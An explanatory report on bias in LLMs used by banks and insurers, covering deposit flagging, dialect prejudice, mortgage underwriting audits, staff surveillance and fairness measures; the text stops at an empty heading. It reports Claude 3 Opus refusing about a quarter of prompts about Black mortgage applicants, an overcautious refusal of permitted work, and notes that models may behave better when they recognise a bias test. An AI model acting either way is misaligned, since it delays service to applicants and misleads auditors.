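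### Classifying the content

Once the software has identified the right person, it must determine whether the text reports anything bad. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested whether names affect this step even when the wording makes the answer clear. One of their sentences describes an ambitious policy plan whose funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof. The right label is "not credible", whether the plan came from Sweden or Algeria.

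They swapped the names of countries, companies and politicians in thousands of such sentences and ran them through 16 models. The tasks included judging companies' financial risk and regulatory violations. On average, the models gave more favourable results for Western and wealthier countries and for Western companies. Writing the prompts in Chinese or Russian did not remove this preference, and it was stronger in larger models.

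Elbouanani and colleagues measured shifts in the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible labels, so their results don't show how often a name changed the final label. A probability can fall from 95% to 90% without changing the label. They also tested famous names and countries, and models may treat the names of private customers differently.

In *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025), Pelosio, Batra and colleagues at the British bank NatWest took an existing set of questions about national stereotypes and replaced the nationalities with typical first names, such as Paolo for an Italian man. In one of the original questions, an employer looks up the criminal records of two job candidates, an Italian and an African, and the model must say who was arrested over links to organised crime. The text doesn't include this information, so the correct answer is "unknown".

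The table shows how often each model guessed when it should have answered "unknown", and what share of those guesses matched the stereotype. The last two columns are calculated from the published bias scores. If a model guessed without regard to stereotypes, 50% of its guesses would match them.

| Model | Guesses, nationality stated | Guesses, names only | Guesses that match the stereotype, nationality stated | Guesses that match the stereotype, names only |
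|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 3.4% | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 14.3% | 77% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.8% | 11.6% | 80% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku | 61.9% | 59.4% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.5% | 6.4% | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% | 14.8% | 68% | 59% |

Replacing nationalities with names weakened the stereotypes but didn't eliminate them. That result may overstate how well names hide nationality in a bank, because a first name can belong to several nationalities, but a customer file also has a surname and often a place of birth. The models are about two years old, and newer ones may guess less.

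When a further sentence revealed who had committed the crime, every model was right at least 94% of the time, and the stereotypes had almost no effect on the answers. Stereotypes are therefore a greater danger when the text is vague, and banks read a lot of vague text. If a news report says only that police "spoke to two businessmen" about a bribe, a model may guess who was guilty.

### Deposits that "could be of foreign origin"

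Bank statements are even vaguer, since a deposit may come with only a few words and a name. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on questions that US mortgage officers ask about bank statements, such as which deposits are unusually large. The statements were synthetic but followed the statistics of 300 real ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing answers. When asked for a list of transactions, all seven models were much more likely to include wrong ones than to leave out right ones.

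To test for bias, the researchers added a deposit labelled "ACH CREDIT" followed by a name, and asked which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin. ACH is the US network for transfers between bank accounts, so the label gives little reason to suspect a foreign source. For each language, they used ten names made from common first names and surnames.

The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. The table gives these rates by language, averaged from the published results for the seven models. Its last column shows the effect of the researchers' confidence filter.

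| Sender's name | Flagged as foreign | Flagged with the confidence filter |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15.7% | 0% |
| Spanish | 50.0% | 0% |
| French | 42.9% | 0% |
| Arabic, in Arabic script | 92.9% | 52.9% |
| Arabic, in Latin letters | 42.9% | 4.3% |
| Hindi, in Devanagari | 92.9% | 52.9% |
| Hindi, in Latin letters | 38.6% | 0% |
| Chinese, in Chinese characters | 91.4% | 60.0% |
| Chinese, in Latin letters | 77.1% | 5.7% |

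The models flagged 92.4% of the names written in Arabic script, Devanagari or Chinese characters, compared with 46.4% of the Spanish and French names. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 flagged all 120 names in the three non-Latin scripts. Writing the same names in Latin letters reduced the overall rate to 52.9%, but the drop was much smaller for Chinese names than for Arabic and Hindi ones.

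US bank statements normally print names in Latin letters, so those rows are the best guide to everyday use. The models varied widely on these names. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the personal names, whatever their language, while Claude flagged 40% of the English names and at least 90% of the others. With only ten names per language, a difference of 10 or 20 points between two models means little, but Claude's gap between English and non-English names is far too large to be due to chance.

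The filter, which Toles and colleagues call CRIT, addresses the models' tendency to list too many transactions. For each transaction, the model states what it must assume to include it, then rates its confidence from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 should require no assumptions, and the program discards any transaction rated lower. This cut the average gap between English and non-English personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points.

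All of the remaining gap comes from names in their original scripts. With the filter, the models flagged no Spanish or French names, and only 7 of the 210 Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters. A lender could therefore get most of the benefit by converting names to Latin letters before using the filter. The exact spelling matters less here than in sanctions screening, because the model doesn't need to recognise the person.

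The filter was less reliable for company names. The average gap fell from 64.9 points to about 49, and GPT-5.5's fell from 78 to 2, but the gap grew from 70 to 78 in Claude and from 64 to 84 in Kimi. Claude and Kimi flagged customers with foreign-sounding employers less often than before, but they still flagged most of them, while they stopped flagging customers whose employers had English names.

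The filter also increased the share of list questions on which GPT-5.5 missed at least one transaction, from 1.3% to 7.7%. Overall accuracy improved for six of the seven models and fell for DeepSeek.

In a second test, Toles and colleagues chose questions unrelated to foreign payments and added a transfer through a US service such as Venmo, a mainly non-US one such as M-Pesa, or an informal system such as hawala. In hawala, a broker in one country takes the cash, a partner in another pays it out, and the two settle up later. Low-income migrant workers often use it to send money home.

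The models listed transfers through non-US services only about 3 points more often than those through US ones. Using informal systems made more difference, though not in every model. Compared with transfers through non-US services, Gemini listed transfers through informal systems 23 points more often and GPT-5.5 18 points more often, while Claude listed them 7 points less often. The filter cut Gemini's difference to 2 points, but with it Claude went from listing them 7 points less often to 18 points more often. Each of these figures depends on a handful of questions, so they are much weaker evidence than the results for names.

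### Whether a name is fair evidence

A Chinese name can be a poor reason to flag a deposit as foreign, even if a deposit from Li Wei is more likely to come from abroad than one from John Smith. Suppose 1% of deposits from people with English names come from abroad, and 5% of deposits from people with Chinese names do. A model that flags every Chinese name would still be wrong 95% of the time. The models were asked which deposits *could* be foreign, but if "could" only means "possibly", they should flag John Smith too.

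A sender's name is rarely fair evidence of where money came from, though it is good evidence of who somebody is, which is why banks use it to search lists and newspapers. A bank usually has much better evidence of the money's origin, such as the country of the sending bank, the currency and the type of payment. If the money came from an account in Ohio, the sender's name adds almost no information about its origin. When these details are missing from the statement, the lender can look them up or ask every applicant for the same document.

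The model also has to interpret the better evidence correctly. Toles and colleagues found that some of Gemini's mistakes on the main benchmark involved the false assumption that all wire transfers are international.

In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) offer a more formal way to separate fair from unfair influence. Suppose a system flags 6% of customers from country A and 2% from country B. If customers from A behaved like those from B but kept their own country on file, it would flag 3% of them. The direct effect of country is the difference between 3% and 2%, or 1 percentage point. The other 3 points of the gap are the indirect effect, which comes from differences in behaviour. Multerer and colleagues usually regard the direct effect as unacceptable and the indirect effect as possibly acceptable.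 In the MortarBench test only the name changed, so the whole gap is a direct effect.

The researchers applied the method to synthetic payments and conventional prediction models. The models whose accuracy improved most with information about country and behaviour tended to have larger fairness problems. They had to infer each account's country, mostly from the name of its bank, so the results illustrate the method but are not a guide to real countries.

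Even the indirect effect needs a justification, as does any rule that burdens one group more than others. For instance, official guidance treats a new account held by a non-domestic customer as a warning sign of money laundering, and many international students hold such accounts.

### Combining the answers into a score

A small effect at each step can become a large one in the final score. If a system multiplies three partial scores and a foreign name raises each by 20%, the final score rises by 73%.

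*JevRisk* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model's answers to questions about a bank customer, including one about occupation, to score the customer's money-laundering risk. Reviewing the 5% of customers with the highest scores would catch an estimated 49.3% of those the bank had rated high risk, compared with 37.7% when ranking by a simple count of red flags. The model checks whether the activity fits the customer's profile, which could help Samira, whose cash deposits are normal for a caterer.

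However, the profile can introduce bias, because nationality and occupation are often correlated. The accuracy figures wouldn't show this bias, since they measure agreement with the bank's own ratings, which may also be biased.

Some firms score risk with a conventional model and use an LLM to explain the score to the analyst. The system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Its designers left out gender and ethnicity but kept age, country of residence and where money goes, which they recognise as possible proxies. They also warn that the LLM's explanation may sway the analyst. Their prompt restricts the LLM to evidence that contributed to the score, and people periodically check its writing for discriminatory framing.

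### Dialect

Customers also reveal their background through the way they write, for example in a complaint or a letter about missed payments. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed that dialect alone could change a model's judgement. Without mentioning race in the prompts, the researchers gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, some with the same meaning, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real".

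In one experiment, the models decided whether to convict a defendant of an unspecified crime, given only a tweet the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The setup is unrealistic, but it isolates the effect of dialect because the tweets contained no evidence of guilt.

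The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Larger ones understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Training on human feedback made models speak more positively about African Americans when asked directly, but had no clear effect on the prejudice triggered by dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English than in mainstream English, and often ranked them below equivalent mainstream texts.

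In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found the same prejudice in three later models: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When rating each tweet separately, they generally scored those in African American English less favorably, mostly by small to moderate amounts.

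The differences grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3. This matters for any system that ranks cases against each other, such as one used to judge which of two customers gave the more believable explanation. Labeling each tweet's dialect further increased the side-by-side differences in two of the three models. These models are now old, and neither study tested financial decisions, so the size of the effect in a bank's current system is unknown.

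### Monitoring staff messages

Banks used to search staff messages mainly for suspicious words and phrases. LLMs can also translate messages and recognise hints or deliberately vague language, according to Capco's *Quarterly Surveillance Newsletter Edition 6* (2026). An LLM should therefore not flag a trader who writes "I could kill for a coffee", but interpreting messages also gives it more opportunities to misunderstand what people mean.

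There appears to be no public test of whether such software wrongly flags some groups of staff more often than others. Behavox (2024), which sells it, wrote to the US derivatives regulator about how many real cases its product finds, how many of its alerts are correct, and how much it reduces the number of alerts. The letter's table of contents lists nothing on differences between groups.

The closest evidence comes from software that judges tone, which a firm might use to look for threats or bullying. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion detectors on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they treated only the judgments of African American annotators who knew the dialect as correct. SpanEmo, a popular detector, wrongly found anger in 25% of the tweets with few or no such features and in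 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often on tweets with many of these features as on those with few or none. Only three annotators judged the dialect tweets, and people write differently to colleagues than on Twitter, so the error rates at a bank would probably differ.

Software that detects offensive language has a similar problem, partly because of how people label its training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that one widely used model scored texts in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average. A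 firm that investigates every message above a fixed toxicity score would therefore investigate people who write in this dialect more often.

Tests of misconduct detection mostly use activity records instead of messages. *ReguSim* (2026) tests whether LLMs can spot market manipulation in trading data. It replaces names that reveal a trader's role with neutral identifiers, which is sensible for measuring accuracy but means the test can't measure the effect of personal names. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 flagged 45 of 385 harmless computer logs as signs of an employee misusing access. At that rate, it is important to know whether some employees get more false alarms than others.

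*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) found that insider-threat alarms can depend on who the employee is. The detectors learned to predict the daily records of ordinary workers in a simulated company, and gave high scores to days they predicted badly. Each record listed the worker's actions and profile details such as their place in the organisation and simulated personality traits. Someone with an unusual profile could therefore score high on an ordinary day.

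When Angdembay scored only the actions, the detector got much better at telling an insider's days of misuse from the same person's normal days. The chance that it ranked a day of misuse above a normal one rose from 68% to 85%. The profile still had some influence, because the detector read it before predicting the actions. When Angdembay replaced the profile in a day's record with another worker's, the same actions became harder for the detector to predict.

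## Recommending credit and insurance decisions

Lenders and insurers can use an LLM in two ways. A lender, for example, can show it the whole application and ask whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate, or have it extract facts from the documents, such as monthly income, for a conventional scoring model to use. Researchers have mostly tested the first use, but the second may suit lenders better. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) point out in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that LLMs usually predict repayment from tables of figures less well than established credit models do. LLMs are good, however, at extracting information from text.

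### How bias passes through each route

Anything in the prompt can affect an LLM's recommendation, even details the lender included only to identify the applicant. If the LLM instead extracts facts for a scoring model, its bias appears in those facts and carries over into the score.

Suppose Daniel earns $4,000 a month in salary and $2,000 from domestic private clients, all of whom have non-English names. The lender counts only domestic income, so it asks an LLM to leave out deposits of foreign origin. If the LLM flagged deposits as foreign at the rates Toles and colleagues found in MortarBench, 74.0% for non-English names and 15.7% for English ones, the lender would on average count $4,520 a month for applicants like Daniel and $5,686 for otherwise identical applicants whose clients have English names. Debt payments of $2,200 a month would take up 49% of the first income and 39% of the second.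 A lender with a limit of 43% would refuse the first applicant and accept the second, although the true figure for both is 37%.

The scoring model in this example applies the same rule to both applicants and never receives a name, so testing it alone would find nothing wrong. A useful test has to start with the bank statement. One advantage of this route is that an employee can check the extracted income against the statement, whereas a bare recommendation to refuse gives the employee nothing to check.

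*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that correctly extracted facts, such as an applicant's occupation, can also act as proxies. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), credit models passed three standard fairness measures even though information about gender still reached them through purely financial variables. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found that an online lender's loan pricing differed between groups in ways that differences in risk did not explain. Giving the pricing model each borrower's race and gender could have reduced the gap, but US law forbids lenders to do that. These studies are about conventional models. An LLM adds to the problem by making it easy to extract many more details from an applicant's documents, any of which could be a proxy.

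### A mortgage experiment with stated race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) reports the fullest test of the first route. The four US finance researchers asked eight models to judge real mortgage applications. They don't expect lenders to hand underwriting to an off-the-shelf LLM, but they chose mortgages because the strict rules on lending might be expected to make a model careful.

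The researchers took 1,000 applications from the 2022 records that US lenders must disclose under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers assigned each application scores of 640, 715 and 790 in turn. At each score, one version gave the applicant's race as Black and another as white, which made six versions of every application. The model had to approve or deny the loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps.

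The analysis fits this equation to the answers:

outcome = *a* × credit score + *b* × Black + loan effect + error

"Black" is 1 if the application lists the applicant's race as Black and 0 if it lists white. The loan effect absorbs everything the six versions have in common, such as income and loan size, so *b* is the average change in the outcome when only the race changes.

For GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in the study, *b* was −8.5 percentage points for approval. It approved about 96% of the white versions and 87% of the Black ones. It also recommended interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher for Black applicants. The researchers converted the approval gap into credit-score points. A score 61 points higher raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the gap was equivalent to 8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61, or about 120 points. The same calculation for interest rates gives about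 30 points.

The table shows all eight models. The credit-score equivalents are calculated from the published coefficients, so they are approximate.

| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Same gap in credit-score points | Interest-rate gap, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.1 | 75 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 | 47 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None (approved everyone) | – | 7 |
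| Llama 3 70B | None detected | – | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.9 | 67 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 8.3 | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | None detected | – | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.5 | 120 | 35 |

On average across the models, Black applicants needed a credit score about 52 points higher for an equal chance of approval and about 22 points higher for an equal interest rate. The July 2024 version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave 120 points for approval as its main figure, but that figure was for GPT-4 Turbo alone. The results did not change between the versions.

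The credit-score figures are easy to misread because they depend on both the size of a model's approval gap and how much weight the model gives to credit scores. Claude 3 Sonnet approved nearly everyone regardless of score, so its gap of only 1.1 percentage points converts to 75 score points. GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 had by far the largest approval gap, but its equivalent in score points is smaller than Sonnet's because it relied heavily on credit scores.

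Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer roughly a quarter of the prompts about Black applicants, even after repeated attempts, and almost none of those about white applicants. When it gave a reason, it was often that the prompt mentioned race. In a live system, these refusals could delay loans to Black applicants.

The gaps were larger for people with weaker applications. For applicants with a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and its interest-rate gap was 47 basis points. Paying 5.88% instead of 5.41% adds about $35,700 in interest to a $334,000 loan over 30 years. The gaps also grew when applicants had high debts relative to their income or wanted to borrow a large share of the property's value.

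GPT-4 Turbo also treated some other groups worse. Stating that an applicant was Hispanic lowered approvals by 1.2 percentage points and raised rates by 12 basis points, compared with leaving race out. Applicants aged 70 got rates 17 basis points higher than those aged 30. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

In a repeat of the main experiment with GPT-4 Turbo three months later, the approval gap was 13.5 percentage points, up from 8.5, and the interest-rate gap was 44 basis points, up from 35. A lender that tests a hosted model only once may therefore be relying on an out-of-date result.

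### Names, cities and repayment

Lenders rarely have a reason to tell a model an applicant's race, but they often include a name and address. Bowen and colleagues therefore ran GPT-4 Turbo again with names that more than 80% of people in a survey perceived as Black or as white. Applicants with Black names were 1.3 percentage points less likely to be approved, and their interest rates were 10 basis points higher. In another test, the application named either the city with the largest share of Black residents in its state or the one with the smallest. Rates were 6 basis points higher for the cities with the largest share, with no clear difference in approvals.

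These effects were much smaller than those of stated race, though the interest-rate gaps were again larger at lower credit scores. Names and cities can also suggest wealth or class, so race may not explain the whole effect.

The researchers tested whether the model's caution about Black applicants had any basis in repayment, using another 1,000 approved mortgages with real credit scores and later payment records. When GPT-4 Turbo had no information about race, its rates broadly followed those of real lenders. Its rates also predicted which borrowers would fall behind on payments, but they added little to the prediction once the analysis included credit scores.

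| Extra interest for Black borrowers, basis points | Before adjusting for credit risk | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 15 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not given | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race given | 68 | 43 |

The adjusted gaps in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the 43-point gap in the last row is not. Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly in how often they fell behind, so the researchers conclude that the model's extra charge for stated race probably doesn't maximise profit.

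The repayment evidence is weaker than the pricing evidence. About 10% of borrowers fell behind on payments, and the estimated difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, so the true difference could be large. The sample also leaves out everyone lenders refused.

### Asking the model to be unbiased

Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question to GPT-4 Turbo. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and the interest-rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. White applicants' approval rate hardly changed, and their interest rates fell by 11 basis points.

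An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well. It closed about 70% of the approval gap, but mostly because approvals of white applicants fell by 4.2 percentage points, while those of Black applicants rose by only about 2. It cut the interest-rate gap by 30%, but rates rose for everyone, including by about 7 basis points for Black applicants. A lender that looks only at the gap would mistake this rate increase for an improvement for Black borrowers.

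The researchers tested these instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo and only when race was stated. They present the instructions as proof that a prompt can help, and do not recommend any particular wording.

### Later audits with different results

Three audits from 2026 changed only the applicant's name and found no reliable gap in lending. One, by Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England, tested open-weight models on synthetic mortgage applications.

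The most recent study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, alongside Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. It combined 12 loan profiles with 40 names and asked each model to rate, approve or rank the applicants. It did the same for job applications and medical cases, for a total of 36 planned comparisons. With that many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for this. In lending, the result closest to significance was a rating 0.045 points higher, on a five-point scale, for applicants with Black names.

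This result is informative because the audit's lending questions would probably have revealed a gap of 1.3 percentage points, like the one GPT-4 Turbo showed for names. There were as many lending questions as yes-or-no hiring questions, which could detect a gap of about half a point. The loan rankings were less sensitive and could have missed a small penalty.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. When asked the purpose of a request containing four identical applications under different names, the models usually described it as a test of bias. They never described a request with a single application that way in their own words, but some chose "fairness test" when it was offered as an option. Recognition therefore remains a possible explanation, though not a strong one.

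*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) also found no lending gap that remained statistically significant after correction in either Llama 3.1 8B or one of Anthropic's Haiku models. It used only 12 loan profiles, drawn from the same collection as Vohra and Ravikiran's, so the two audits are not independent.

Their study also explains how an audit can mistake random variation for an effect of applicants' names. Suppose a model's scores for the same application differ by 2 points on average between two runs. If an auditor runs the application once under each of six names that have no effect on the score, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 4.5 points on average, because the range of six random scores tends to be wider than the range of two. Comparing 4.5 with 2 makes the names appear to matter, a mistake Morla and colleagues made in an earlier draft. The correct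 comparison is between the range across six names and the range across six runs under the same name.

The fourth audit, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), found large gaps. It tested four small open-weight models on 8,373 real applications that US lenders had denied, using two versions of each that differed only in the neighbourhood. One version gave the original area's share of minority residents and its relative income. The other gave the figures for a mostly white area with a similar income in the same metropolitan region.

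Llama 3.1 8B denied applications from minority areas more often than matched applications from white areas, by an average of 12.0 percentage points. The gap was largest for Hispanic areas in New York, where the model denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% for the matched white areas. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama trained for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral.

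Even Mistral gave different reasons when it denied both versions. It usually listed more reasons for the minority area, and it gave the reason "other" in 51.3% of cases for Hispanic areas in New York, compared with 7.7% for the white areas. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, since an applicant can't correct or dispute "other". The finance model cited credit history more often for many minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

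### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Models | Signal of race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Eight from 2023–24 | Stated race | Rate gap in all eight, approval gap in five |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Name or city | Small gaps |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Open-weight models | Name | No gap |
| Morla and colleagues | Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B | Name | No reliable gap |
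| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five current models | Name | No reliable gap |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Four small open-weight models | Neighbourhood's minority share | Gaps in three, tiny in the fourth |

Developers may have trained this bias out of newer models, or even reversed it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on job applications and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points, while the direction reversed in newer models. But a model's age can't explain all the differences. Llama 3.1 8B showed no reliable gap for names in two of the audits and the largest gap for neighbourhoods in another. In the mortgage experiment, GPT-4 from 2023 had no detectable approval gap, while the later GPT-4 Turbo had one.

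The use of names instead of stated race is a better-supported explanation, because Bowen and colleagues tested both signals on the same model and the same loans. Replacing stated race with a name removed about 85% of the approval gap and 71% of the interest-rate gap. Agarwal and colleagues report that a separate experiment by Cook and Kazinnik, which stated race, also found gaps. The minority share of a neighbourhood is also a direct signal, since it puts race into the prompt as a number.

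**Different prompts.** Prompts differ in what they include, how they present it and what they ask for. Agarwal and colleagues could not include credit scores, because HMDA data lacks them, and they acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-weight models loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several formats, including a list of fields such as "age: 32, sex: female" and an ordinary sentence about a 32-year-old female applicant. The format changed both the models' accuracy and the gap in how they treated men and women. Some formats that improved accuracy widened the gap.

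Approval decisions are a coarse measure of bias. In the mortgage experiment, all eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including three with no detectable approval gap. The 10-basis-point effect of names is equivalent to raising the rate by half a point for one applicant in five, which an audit of approvals alone would miss.

Prompt instructions don't give consistent results either. In the neighbourhood audit, telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the area's demographics cut its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The prompts were not in the format these models had been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

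The kind of signal is probably the largest part of the explanation, and newer training may well be part of it too. Rerunning the original mortgage experiment on current models, with stated race, names and neighbourhoods, would separate the two, but none of these audits did that. The reassuring results also apply only to the question the auditors asked. In MortarBench, names strongly affected several recent models' answers about which deposits could be foreign, and a lender may use both kinds of answer in the same loan file.

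### Insurance

No published study appears to test whether a language model treats groups differently when it underwrites policies, handles claims or scores them for fraud, but software for such testing is available. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) at CVS Health, the US owner of the insurer Aetna, released *LangFair*, a free tool that firms can use to test for bias in their own uses of an LLM.

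The lending audits are only a rough guide to bias in insurance claims, because a mortgage application is mostly numbers, while a claim often includes the customer's own account of an accident. Dialect and second-language errors can more easily affect a judgment about whether that account is honest. An LLM could recommend an investigation directly, or it could report an "inconsistent statement" to a conventional fraud model, which would raise the claim's fraud score even if the claimant had only used the wrong tense.

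Lawsuits have alleged bias in automated claims handling but have not yet proven it. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a 2022 case, homeowners allege that the US insurer's algorithms flag Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny more often than white customers' claims, according to *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a summary by their lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. The *Class Action Complaint* relies on a survey of about 800 Black and white homeowners. Jacqueline Huskey says State Farm's delay in handling her roof claim led to water damage in her kitchen and two bathrooms, Courthouse News reported. A survey like this can show that customers had different experiences, but it can't easily show whether software or staff caused the difference.

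In September 2023 a judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, finding a plausible link between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). The plaintiffs still have to prove that link. The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, according to *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a case summary by Haska and Younas (2023) that Younas later updated.

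Two other suits make related allegations against State Farm. In one, a property company alleges that the insurer presumes claims from mostly Black postcodes in Illinois to be fraudulent. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024) reported that a judge refused to decide that case in the insurer's favour without a trial. In the other, a couple in Alabama allege that State Farm used discriminatory algorithms to delay and deny claims from elderly, disabled Black homeowners, according to Romero's *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* (2025).

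## Measuring error rates by group

Homeowners who accuse an insurer of biased claims handling have to rely on surveys, but the insurer could use its own records to count errors. For each customer, it would need to know what the software decided, what the correct decision was and which group the customer belongs to. Firms in this field usually lack at least one of these facts. Even when a firm has all three, the usual measures of fairness can contradict each other.

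### One system, two groups

Suppose a bank screens 10,000 customers in group A and 10,000 in group B for money laundering. Each group contains 20 launderers, and we assume for now that the bank knows who they are.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers flagged (true positives, TP) | 16 | 16 |
| Launderers missed (false negatives, FN) | 4 | 4 |
| Innocent customers flagged (false positives, FP) | 200 | 600 |
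| Innocent customers left alone (true negatives, TN) | 9,780 | 9,380 |

Several measures can summarise these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 7.4% | 2.6% |

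A bank that compared only detection rates would miss two differences between the groups. An innocent person in group B is three times as likely to face an alert as one in group A, and an alert from group B is much less likely to identify a launderer. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the system correctly classifies 98% of group A and 94% of group B, while a system that never raised an alert would correctly classify 99.8% of both.

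The selection rate doesn't measure whether alerts are correct, but people often use it because it requires no information about who is guilty. Under the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. That rule assumes that being selected is the favorable outcome, as it is in hiring. With alerts, the favorable outcome is not being flagged, which is the case for 97.8% of group A and 93.8% of group B. The ratio of those rates is 0.96, well above the 80% threshold, but the ratio of the shares flagged is 0.35, well below it. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, warn that the rule is not a legal test of discrimination, and that it misses some practices that deserve scrutiny and flags some that don't.

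Subtracting the rates can mislead too. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) counts a gap between men and women as significant if it exceeds 0.05. The bank's false positive rates differ by 0.04, so the bank would pass. To catch such gaps, the paper also divides each one by the larger of the two rates, which gives 0.67 for the bank. On two synthetic sets of card payments, the gaps in precision and false positive rates became significant only after this division.

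Their audit also shows that the measured gap between groups can depend on how the threshold is set. In one dataset, the system detected fraud about equally well for men and women when both had the same threshold. A gap appeared when the researchers gave each sex its own threshold, chosen so that both had five false alerts for every correct one.

Calibration applies to the score behind the alerts. A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score are equally likely to be launderers, whichever group they belong to:

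P(launderer | score *s*, group A) = P(launderer | score *s*, group B), for every *s*

A score is calibrated across groups if customers with the same score are equally likely to be launderers in each group. For example, if 5% of the group A customers who score 74 are launderers, 5% of the group B customers who score 74 must be too. Even with a calibrated score, precision, the share of alerts that are correct, can differ between groups. If most flagged customers in group A score in the 90s and most in group B score in the low 70s, precision will be higher for group A.

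### Why the measures conflict

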